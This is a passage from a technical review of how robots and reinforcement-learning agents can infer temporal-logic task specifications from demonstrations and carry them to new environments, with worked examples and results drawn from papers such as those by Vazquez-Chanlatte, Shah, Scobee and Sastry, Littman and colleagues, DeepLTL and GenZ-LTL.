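The formula alone would give a condition and its opposite the same score. If random agents avoid lava 40% of the time and all five demonstrators avoid it, "avoid lava" scores (1/0.4)⁵, or about 98. "Touch lava" also scores about 98, because five failures to touch lava are as unlikely by chance as five successes at avoiding it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore exclude any candidate that demonstrators satisfy less often than random agents do. They treat the remaining candidates as equally probable before seeing the demonstrations.

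### Searching the candidates

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a condition is quick, but calculating a chance rate can be very slow because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that satisfy the condition. The search algorithm avoids most of these calculations by using the fact that some candidates imply others.

If every trajectory that satisfies A also satisfies B, then A's chance rate can't be higher than B's. When the same demonstrations satisfy both, A therefore scores at least as well, and the algorithm can ignore B. It works as follows:

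1. Arrange the candidates in a graph, with arrows from each candidate to the broader ones it implies. "False", which no trajectory satisfies, is at the start, and "true", which every trajectory satisfies, is at the end.
2. Go through the graph from "false" outwards, counting the demonstrations that satisfy each candidate.
3. Skip a candidate if one of its immediate predecessors has the same count.
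4. Otherwise, calculate its chance rate and its score, and keep the best candidate so far.

For example, the conditions might be "recharge within 5 steps", "within 10 steps", "within 20 steps" and "within 30 steps", each of which implies the next. If all five demonstrators recharge after six to nine steps, the numbers of demonstrations that satisfy these conditions are 0, 5, 5 and 5. "False" also has a count of 0, so the algorithm skips "within 5 steps". It calculates the chance rate for "within 10 steps" and skips the last two conditions, which have the same count.

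### The gridworld experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the algorithm on the gridworld with lava, water, drying tiles and chargers. The robot already had a specification for recharging and avoiding lava. A person gave five demonstrations to convey the other rule, that the robot must not recharge while wet.

Each candidate combined the known task with one new condition, using the "and" rule for specifications. A small grammar generated the new conditions from the four colours, "not", "and", "if … then", "since", "once" and "historically". The researchers removed trivially false conditions, which left 930 candidates. Some included odd conditions, such as requiring the robot to be wet before entering lava.

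The algorithm calculated 172 chance rates, about 18% of the number that an exhaustive search would need, and finished in about 95 seconds. It selected exactly the drying rule. The rule also has a shorter form that fits the grammar well: "historically: if (not brown since blue), then not yellow". This means that whenever the robot has been in the water and hasn't dried off since, it is not on a charger.

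The algorithm succeeded here, but the experiment covered only one rule on one grid, with one set of five demonstrations. The correct rule was among the candidates, and the paper doesn't report how often the method would succeed with other demonstrations. The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning is also uneven. In the lava example, the reward learner had to infer the lava penalty from behaviour, but in this experiment the robot knew from the start that lava was forbidden. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether specification inference would have learned to avoid lava.

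### The narrowest condition wins

Among nested conditions that all the demonstrations satisfy, the narrowest is the least likely to be satisfied by chance, so it gets the highest score. The search algorithm relies on this property, which also causes problems with incidental behaviour.

Suppose demonstrators are trying to win a race against fast rivals, and every demonstrator finishes within 12 seconds. Random action wins 10% of the time and wins within 12 seconds 5% of the time. After five demonstrations, "win within 12 seconds" is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable as "win", and after 20 it is about a million times as probable. More demonstrations against the same rivals therefore strengthen the mistaken conclusion that the time limit is part of the task.

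A few slower wins may not correct it either. If 18 of the 20 winners finish within 12 seconds and two take longer, "win" scores 10²⁰, while "win within 12 seconds" scores

(0.9/0.05)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.95)² ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁰.

The narrower condition is still about four times as probable. The method treats the two slower wins as failed attempts to finish in time, so the tolerance that helps it handle real mistakes also keeps it from ruling out the wrong condition.

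In the extreme case, where the candidates include every possible set of trajectories, the best specification accepts the demonstrated trajectories and nothing else. With 64,000 equally likely trajectories and five different demonstrations, its chance rate is 5/64,000, so each demonstration multiplies its score by 12,800.

Judging trajectories as pass or fail therefore doesn't prevent a learner from including incidental behaviour in the specification. The gridworld learner couldn't pick "recharge within 10 steps" because its grammar couldn't express it. A suitable list of candidates can keep habits out of the specification, and so can a prior, which makes some candidates more probable than others before the learner sees any demonstrations.

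How strong a prior needs to be depends on the number of demonstrations. Suppose a prior makes "win" 1,000 times as probable as "win within 12 seconds" because "win" is simpler. "Win" is still more probable after five demonstrations, but after ten the evidence favors the narrower condition by 1,024 to 1, which makes that condition slightly more probable.

### Weighing fit against simplicity

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already made simplicity an explicit aim. They look for temporal logic formulas that are short and explain the demonstrations well. To find good compromises between these two goals, they use genetic programming, which varies and recombines formulas.

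Their measure of fit also distinguishes small violations from large ones. A trajectory's "violation cost" is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula. With the formula "always on the pavement" and a discount factor of 0.9, a walker who steps into the road only at step 3 has a violation cost of 0.9³, or about 0.73. One who spends the first 20 steps in the road has a violation cost of about 8.8. A formula explains the demonstrations well if their violation cost is much lower than that of random behaviour.

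Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in two simple environments. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that it is slow even with two states and two actions, because it must combine the whole environment with an automaton for each formula.

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) restricts the candidate specifications with a template. Each specification consists of conditions that must always hold, sub-tasks that the agent must eventually complete, and rules about their order. The method doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it assumes that a random trajectory has an even chance of satisfying each clause rather than calculating the actual chance. Each additional clause therefore doubles the probability that the method assigns to a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula.

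The doubling rule again favours narrow specifications. Shah and colleagues tested the effect of removing this preference in a simulation where an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. When extra clauses gave a formula no advantage, the learner put too much weight on simple formulas that captured little of the task. It was better at recovering the complete specification with the doubling rule. Without some preference for narrow specifications, a learner has no reason to choose "visit the places in this order" over "visit the places".

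Shah and colleagues also recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. The tableware varied, but the positions were fixed, and the only rule about order was that the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that sequence when stacked. The researchers compared two priors over the possible orderings, one that allowed separate chains of sub-tasks and one that allowed branching trees.

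With the first prior, the learner identified the correct specification in every test. With the second prior and all 71 demonstrations, its best guess included an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. People had followed this order in all but four demonstrations, although the task didn't require it. Incidental behaviour had thus entered a yes-or-no specification, and changing only the prior prevented this.

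The extra rule does little harm here, since a robot that always places the fork first still sets the table correctly. The rule would matter more for a robot that judges other people's work, because that robot would reject a correctly set table if the spoon was placed first.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) extended the method to learn from unacceptable examples as well as acceptable ones. Labels can supply information that ordinary demonstrations leave out. For example, if a person labels a win in 14 seconds as acceptable, the label contradicts "win within 12 seconds", whereas an unlabelled slow win might look like a mistake.

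### Chance and failed demonstrations

The 2018 model uses only whether a demonstration passes or fails, so it can misread an attempt that fails because of bad luck. In an example from *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), wind blows a robot off course as it tries to reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. An observer can tell the robot's goal from its attempted moves, even though it never succeeds.

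When the assumed success rate was 90%, the 2018 model ranked the true task last among the candidates, behind "avoid red", "reach yellow" and even "no task". This follows from the formula, because if demonstrators nearly always succeed at a task, a failure is strong evidence that they were doing something else.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced maximum entropy with maximum causal entropy, the version that accounts for random outcomes. Their model predicts how a demonstrator would act at each step, including after a slip. Under this model, the true task was more than three times as likely as any other candidate, given the same failed demonstration.

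They also tested the learner on six demonstrations of the full gridworld task, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The failed demonstration was not labeled. The table gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of each candidate's likelihood to that of "no task", so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood.

| Candidate | Log-likelihood |
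|---|---|
| avoid lava, recharge and obey the drying rule | 27 |
| recharge and obey the drying rule | 15 |
| recharge | 5 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| no task | 0 |
| avoid lava and obey the drying rule | −2 |
| obey the drying rule | −10 |
| avoid lava | −22 |

The true task is about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up. "Avoid lava" ranks below "no task", presumably because someone who cared only about avoiding lava would have kept further away from it. A condition that the demonstrators satisfied more often than chance could never rank below "no task" under the 2018 score.

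The calculation is also manageable because the method merges histories that have the same consequences for the task. The resulting diagram grows only linearly with trajectory length, and it had 577 nodes for the true task.

The causal model doesn't solve the problem of narrow conditions, because in a deterministic environment it matches the 2018 model and still ranks "win within 12 seconds" above "win". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested only eight candidate specifications, left open how to choose candidates in general, and called good priors essential to avoid overfitting.

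### A better comparison than random action

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) compares demonstrators with an agent that already has a goal. The learner knows a basic reward, such as reaching an exit by a short route, and tries to infer which states, actions or features of the environment are forbidden.

If a constraint excludes trajectories that would otherwise have a total probability of *p*, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely. Suppose half of the people heading for the exit would normally cross a certain tile, but none of ten demonstrators does. Forbidding the tile makes the demonstrations 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. This calculation is the same as the 2018 score for a condition that every demonstration satisfies, except that the chance rate is now the rate among people pursuing the basic goal.

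The change can reduce the effect of incidental behaviour. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, a rule forbade the agent to move diagonally up and left. The learner didn't infer this rule because the goal was in the other direction, so the agent would hardly ever have made that move anyway.

In the race example, the same idea would mean comparing the demonstrators with runners who only want to win. If such runners finish within 12 seconds 95% of the time, adding the time limit makes 20 fast wins only 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8, times as likely. The factor was about a million when the comparison was with random action. But predicting how such runners would behave requires a good model of the rivals and the risks.

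Scobee and Sastry point out that, even with this comparison, an unrestricted search would forbid every action that nobody demonstrated. Their algorithm therefore adds one simple constraint at a time, choosing the one that excludes the most probability without contradicting any demonstration. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm matched the observed behaviour closely but inferred many constraints that didn't exist.

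In an experiment with 16 volunteers, the method first learned a basic reward from recordings of people walking across an empty space, then looked for constraints in recordings of people walking around an obstacle. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three unobstructed patches of floor as forbidden. The method can find a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, and it can't represent constraints that depend on what happened earlier.

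### Larger sets of candidates

The 2018 algorithm needs a list of candidate specifications and has to work out which ones imply which others. This becomes impractical if the list has to include every small automaton instead of a few hundred formulas.

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid building the list. Their motivating example is a robot that the wind pushes into the water on its way to a charger. The robot then goes out of its way to visit a drying tile. If its task were only to recharge and avoid lava, this detour would be surprising. The search uses such surprises as clues:

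1. Propose an automaton that fits the current set of examples, each of which is a trajectory labelled "pass" or "fail". The set is empty at first.
2. Work out how someone with that task would act, and which parts of the demonstrations would be surprising.
3. Find a trajectory whose label, if changed, would make the demonstrations less surprising. Here, that could be the direct route from the water to the charger, which the current automaton passes.
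4. Add this trajectory with the changed label ("fail") to the examples, and propose a new automaton.

The labels are guesses, so the algorithm can later discard them. It prefers automata with short descriptions, and in the experiments it needed only one or two demonstrations to identify a task. With so little data, a preference for simplicity can easily outweigh the evidence for a narrower condition. For example, an automaton for "win within 12 seconds" must track time, so its description is longer than the one for "win".

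Topper and colleagues search directly for reward machines. Even their small problems have millions of possible machines. Using the 2018 algorithm would have meant comparing trillions of pairs, which they estimate would take weeks or months. Their method starts with a random machine, makes random changes to it, and usually keeps a change if the new machine explains the demonstrations better. Early in the search, it also accepts many changes that make the machine worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

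For the recharging gridworld, this search examined 2,000 machines, but it used 1,000 demonstrations of 25 steps each. The 2018 experiment used five demonstrations, though its robot already knew most of the task. In another environment, delivering strong coffee to an office earned 2 and weak coffee earned 1. A single specification couldn't express that weak coffee is worth half as much. The somewhat erratic expert earned 1.37 per trial on average, while an agent trained on the inferred machine earned 2.

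### Tasks that behaviour can't tell apart

Several reward machines may explain even an unlimited set of demonstrations equally well. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies how much a learner can recover if it knows exactly how the demonstrator acts in each state after every possible history up to a certain length.

If a demonstrator acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, the reward machine must be in a different machine state after each. For instance, after visiting room A a guard turns left in the hall, but after visiting room B the guard turns right, so the guard must remember which room came last. The method collects all such pairs of histories and finds the smallest machine that reaches different states after the two histories in each pair. It then uses ordinary inverse reinforcement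 learning to fill in the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are always enough for the learner to recover a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one in that environment. Here |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a patrol through four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, with a four-state machine, this length is 16 × 4² = 256. In practice, histories of length six were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its states.

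Another of their examples was much more ambiguous. A robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. After it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every step. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it received 0.2 once and then nothing more. In both cases its later actions didn't affect the reward, so it acted at random, and its behaviour after success was the same as after failure.

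More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted this behaviour. A three-state machine also fitted it, so choosing the smallest machine that fits would not recover the true one. Preferring smaller machines helps exclude accidental details, but it can also remove a distinction the designer cares about.

The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, and Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a limited number of demonstrations to later work. It also assumes that the learner knows which propositions hold in each state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) drops the second assumption, so the learner must infer the propositions and the reward machine together.

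A learner can resolve the remaining ambiguity by asking questions, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). In the race, it could show someone a win in 14 seconds and ask whether it counts. A single reliable "yes" would rule out the 12-second limit, even though 20 ordinary demonstrations had made that limit a million times more probable.

People can also state the task themselves. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes growing interest in using language models to translate ordinary instructions into temporal logic. A coach who writes "win the race" doesn't have to mention 12 seconds, but might forget to mention staying in lane, which every demonstration would have shown.

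Demonstrations can still teach a robot how to carry out the instructions. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses them to teach individual behaviours, such as switching on a light. Once the robot is in use, a person supplies the formula that combines these behaviours. Ten behaviours give 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of five, so demonstrating each sequence separately would be impractical.

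## Carrying a task to new environments

Part of the 2018 case for specifications is that they still work when the environment changes, while learned rewards may not. Removing a charger changes the layout, and a slippery floor changes the dynamics. The task can also change, as when a robot that can fetch coffee and can fetch the mail has to do both. A representation that generalises should identify the intended behaviour in each new case without adjustment.

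A reward function can favour the same actions in a new environment and still fail to carry over the task. A reward of 0 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other makes the prescribed actions optimal under any transition probabilities, even if a new wall blocks the route and the agent should act differently.

### One reward for several environments

Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.7 that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. Their example amounts to two buildings with the same hall and two rooms. From the hall, a robot enters room 1 or room 2 at random. In the first building, button 1 keeps it in its current room and button 2 sends it to the other. In the second building, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task is to press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2.

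In the first building, a robot that does the task ends up in room 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 expresses the task. In the second building, the same button presses keep the robot in room 2, so the two rewards must be swapped. No reward that depends only on the room expresses the task in both buildings.

This example shows less than the theorem's wording suggests. If the designer wanted the robot to stay in room 1, a reward of 1 for room 1 would work in both buildings. The conflict arises because the task is defined by which buttons the robot presses, regardless of what they do. A reward that depends on both the room and the action also removes the conflict, since it can reward the right presses directly. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only rewards on states, but they suspect that similar cases exist for other rewards.

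A reward on states and actions that expresses a task in one environment may not express it in another, as the robot that shuttles between two stations shows. This example is not in the paper. Suppose the designer wants the robot to press button 1 at both stations and considers the stations equally important, so a policy that presses button 1 only at station 0 should rank equally with one that presses it only at station 1. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the extra reward for pressing button 1 instead of button 2 at each station, and let *d*₀ and *d*₁ be the discounted numbers of visits. The two policies tie only if *d*₀*r*₀ = *d*₁*r*₁. On the original track, with γ at 0.9, *d*₀ is 5.26 and *d*₁ is 4.74, so *r*₀ must be 0.9 times *r*₁. On a track where the robot leaves station 0 once and then stays at station 1, *d*₀ is 1 and *d*₁ is 9, so *r*₀ must be 9 times *r*₁. Both conditions hold only if the two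 extra rewards are 0, in which case the reward no longer favors button 1 at either station.

A designer can easily find a common reward, if one exists, by solving a single linear program. Proposition 4.6 covers any finite set of environments with the same states and actions. Each environment adds linear constraints on the same unknown rewards, and the program either returns a reward that works in all of them or shows that none exists.

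This helps in the invented lava example. The original grid required a lava penalty above 2.1 and the changed grid one above 5.8, so any penalty above 5.8 works in both. For this task, the designer would only have needed a list that included both grids, whereas Abel and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. But the method needs the transition probabilities of every environment in advance, so it can't take unforeseen environments into account.

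### A penalty that works until the floor gets slippery

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare a reward to a computer program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. A good program should work on every input without being rewritten. They argue that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to specify a task across environments. They therefore want an intermediate language from which a computer can derive the reward.

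Their main example amounts to a choice between two corridors. In the narrow corridor, the robot always bumps into a table once and then reaches the goal. In the wide corridor, it usually reaches the goal without touching anything, but with probability *p* it slips and stays jammed against a table for ever. The task is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal without a collision. The wide corridor is always the right choice, because it achieves this with probability 1 − *p* and the narrow one never does.

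Suppose the goal earns 1, each step in contact with a table costs *r*, and γ is 0.8. The narrow corridor is worth 0.8 − *r*. Being jammed for ever costs *r*(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5*r*, so the wide corridor is worth 0.8(1 − *p*) − 5*pr*. The robot chooses the wide corridor if

*r*(1 − 5*p*) > 0.8*p*.

When *p* is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. When *p* is 0.3, the left side is −0.5*r*, so no positive penalty works. A negative penalty below −0.48 would work, but it would reward the robot for hitting tables. The problem is worse for a more patient agent. When γ is 0.99, being jammed incurs a total penalty of 100*r*, and no positive penalty works once the chance of slipping reaches 1%.

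Littman and colleagues say that no reward function gives the right incentive here, but that holds only if every collision carries the same penalty. A designer who knew the map could penalise collisions with the table in the narrow corridor and ignore those with the table in the wide one. But that reward would be specific to this building, and they want one that also applies in other buildings.

They trace the failure to missing memory. The task depends on whether the robot has ever collided, but the return counts how many steps it spends in contact. One bit of memory lets the designer penalise only the first collision. Even then, the right penalty depends on the environment, because the condition becomes *r* > 0.8*p*/(1 − *p*). The threshold is about 0.09 when *p* is 0.1, but 7.2 when *p* is 0.9. Using the bit to cancel any goal reward after a collision works for every *p* below 1, because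 the narrow corridor is then worth 0 and the wide one always more than 0. This is the pass-or-fail condition "no collision until the goal", and it needs no penalty.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues avoid ordinary temporal logic because tiny errors in an agent's estimates can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that never leaves a good state satisfies "always good" with certainty, but one that leaves with probability 0.001 per step is almost sure to fail eventually.

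Their variant, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), gives each temporal operator a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually *a*" means that *a* happens before the operator expires, and "always *a*" means that *a* holds until it expires. With an expiry probability of 10%, an agent that leaves the good state with probability 0.001 per step satisfies "always good" with probability 0.99, so a small error in estimating the probability of leaving has a small effect.

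To find a policy, a computer combines the environment with a small process that tracks the formula, much as it would with a reward machine. Reaching the accepting state earns a reward of 1. One of their formulas requires the robot to reach red without touching blue, and then to go to green. The same formula works unchanged on two grids of 25 cells, each of which has 98 states once combined with it. On the grid with a blue wall between red and green, the best policy goes around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, since the formula no longer forbids touching blue.

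An operator that expires with probability 1 − γ at each step has the same effect as a discount factor of γ, so it brings back the preference for speed. In the earlier choice between a sure route of 20 steps and a risky one of 5, a 10% chance of expiry per step favours the risky route, as a discount factor of 0.9 does. A 1% chance favours the sure route, but the risky route would be better if a change of layout made the sure route 28 steps long. GLTL therefore solves the problem of the two corridors, but the choice between a safe route and a fast one still depends on distances in the building.

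A specification can also keep its meaning in a new environment but fail to guide the robot. If every route to a charger now crosses lava, every trajectory fails "recharge and never touch lava", so the specification ranks standing still no higher than walking into the lava. A reward with a large lava penalty would keep the robot where it is. The designer of a specification has to add a fallback, such as "if you can't recharge, at least avoid lava", and rank it below the original task.

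### Propositions and labels

Alur and colleagues distinguish ordinary reward functions, which assign numbers to particular states and actions, from abstract specifications, which refer only to propositions. A reward function therefore has no meaning in an environment with different states and actions. The specification "never lava, and eventually a charger" can apply to a grid, a warehouse or a drone, provided that each has its own labelling function to determine which propositions are true in each state.

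Numerical rewards can use propositions too. Alur and colleagues define an abstract reward machine that gives rewards for labels. In the 2018 lava example, the reward depended on features such as "on a lava tile" rather than on positions. It could still be applied to the changed grid, but the robot following it went through the lava. Propositions make a task portable, but whether it is still correct in a new environment depends on things like the size of a penalty.

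Much of the difficulty in carrying a task to a new environment lies in the labels. Umili and colleagues observe that different domains can often share the same temporal knowledge, while recognising the symbols is specific to each domain. They add that most research assumes perfect labels. The robot's sensors may not even be able to make the distinction a proposition requires. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) establishes conditions under which a given way of tying propositions to the robot's interactions with its environment is enough to express a task.

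The drying rule provides a case in which the formula transfers and the label fails. Suppose a robot uses a camera to recognise water, and its designers tuned the camera in a brightly lit building where water looks blue. In a dim basement, water looks grey, like the floor. The robot walks through a puddle and then onto a charger:

| What happens | Label from the camera | "Wet now" | "Has recharged while wet" |
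|---|---|---|---|
| steps into water | plain | 0 (should be 1) | 0 |
| steps onto the charger | yellow | 0 (should be 1) | 0 (should be 1) |

The trajectory passes even though the robot has done what the rule forbids. The rule is as correct in the basement as it was upstairs, but one missed label is enough to cause this error because the memory carries the mistake forward until it affects the result.

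False alarms can also be a problem. If the camera mistakes 1% of plain tiles for lava, independently at each step, a faultless trajectory of 100 steps passes "never lava" with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A robot might still learn from such labels, since they reduce the chance of passing by the same factor on all routes of that length. But anyone using the specification to check single trajectories would reject about 63% of the faultless ones. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous for training. If the camera always mistakes a yellow poster for a charger, the robot can learn to drive to the poster. The same would happen with a numerical reward for "yellow".

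### Policies that take a formula as input

Stating a task correctly in a new environment doesn't give the robot the skill to do it. Some researchers try to train a single policy that accepts any formula, so that an agent can attempt a task it has never practised.

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) gave the policy the formula itself, encoded by a neural network, and drew tasks from sets of up to about 10³⁹. After each step, the system rewrites the formula to leave only what remains to be done. Once the robot has visited the kitchen, "eventually (kitchen, and eventually office)" becomes "eventually office". The policy doesn't need to remember the visit, but it has to learn what the temporal operators mean.

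*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) takes that job away from the policy. It turns the formula into an automaton and lists the paths through it that satisfy the task. Each path becomes a sequence of what to reach and what to avoid, such as "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow". The policy is trained on random sequences, and the system chooses a path using a learned estimate of the policy's chance of success.

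DeepLTL was tested on formulas it had not seen in training. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with letters in random positions. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot steers between randomly placed coloured zones, which it senses with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. DeepLTL succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on five LetterWorld formulas and in 90% to 98% on six ZoneEnv formulas. LTL2Action's success rates were 41% to 79% in LetterWorld and 14% to 93% in ZoneEnv.

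This work still uses numerical rewards. During training, the DeepLTL agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Jackermeier and Abate discount rewards at every step to get efficient policies, and they accept that this may slightly reduce the probability of success.

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) criticise the −1 penalty because it lets a policy trade safety for progress on the task, even though a single violation makes the formula unsatisfiable. Their system, GenZ-LTL, treats things to avoid as a hard constraint on learning. It also gives the policy one subgoal at a time and only the observations relevant to that subgoal, so the policy sees nothing new when the formula is long. The table gives average success rates on eight formulas per environment. GCRL-LTL is an earlier method that combines policies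 for single propositions.

| Method | LetterWorld, simpler | LetterWorld, harder | ZoneEnv, simpler | ZoneEnv, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's losses on the harder formulas to sequences longer than any it trained on. They took the simpler formulas from the DeepLTL paper but measured lower success rates for DeepLTL on LetterWorld than Jackermeier and Abate had, so small differences between the studies mean little. The two methods differ more in safety. On three ZoneEnv tasks that never end, DeepLTL violated the constraint in 39%, 38% and 13% of trials, compared with 7%, 3% and 3% for GenZ-LTL. Some of that improvement may come from the simpler observations rather than the constraint.

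Every method did worse when the environment had larger zones or more of them, but GenZ-LTL kept the highest success rate. If a subgoal is impossible, GenZ-LTL abandons it after a time limit and tries another way of satisfying the formula.

Agents that work on one subgoal at a time can do worse on tasks that require planning ahead. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) altered ZoneEnv so that all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that required such planning, GenZ-LTL, which works on one subgoal at a time, succeeded 49% to 65% of the time. DeepLTL, which uses the whole sequence, achieved 78% to 89%, and their own system, StructLTL, achieved 92% to 94%.

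StructLTL also changes how the policy receives each step. Suppose a robot can make progress with *a* alone, with *a* and *b*, with *a* and *d*, or with all three. DeepLTL gives the policy a list of these four combinations, while StructLTL gives it the formula "*a* and not *c*". This helps with new combinations of familiar conditions. In a simulated warehouse with crates and vases, the researchers trained agents on at most two conditions at once and tested them on three. On six such tasks, StructLTL succeeded 77% to 97% of the time, while DeepLTL succeeded 70% to 78% of the time on three and 4% to 12% on the others.

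These results are strong for new formulas and, where positions are random, for new layouts, but they are weaker evidence about new dynamics or new kinds of object, because the robots and propositions stayed the same. *PlatoLTL* (2026) addresses part of this problem by allowing propositions with parameters. One limitation that Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues list is that their system, like earlier ones, relies on a labelling function that is always right. The studies also compare formula-based methods with one another rather than with agents that have a hand-written Markov reward for each task, so the success rates don't show how much an agent gains from having a formula.

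### From instructions to formulas

Recent systems use models trained on large amounts of text and images to address the labels and the formula together. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates a reward machine from a description of the task. A vision-language model identifies which propositions are true from images of the scene. It also estimates how close the agent is to the machine's next step, and the agent earns reward for getting closer.

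Parac and colleagues tested RM-VLM on grid navigation, robot manipulation and collecting objects in a 3D world. It succeeded more often in all three than existing methods that obtain rewards from vision-language models. This comes closer to a comparison with reward-based agents than the studies of formula-based policies do, but RM-VLM also trains its agent with numerical rewards, so the experiment compares two ways of producing them.

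*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) presents a system that learns the meaning of each symbol from a small set of recorded trajectories and uses the rules of the formal language to work out what combinations of symbols mean. The system can then produce frequent rewards for any reward machine that uses those symbols. On difficult tasks where success is rare, it handled new tasks better than a system that learned to interpret whole instructions directly. This is evidence for the compositional part of the 2018 argument, that a robot that can recognise "crate" and "door" doesn't need examples of every task that mentions both.

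A translated formula can be wrong in a way that testing in one building won't reveal. A language model asked to translate "the kitchen and then the office" might write "eventually (kitchen, and eventually office)", which also allows a visit to the office before the kitchen. In a building where the kitchen is closer, the robot goes to the kitchen first, and the formula looks correct. The mistake appears only when the robot moves to a building where the shortest way to the kitchen leads through the office.
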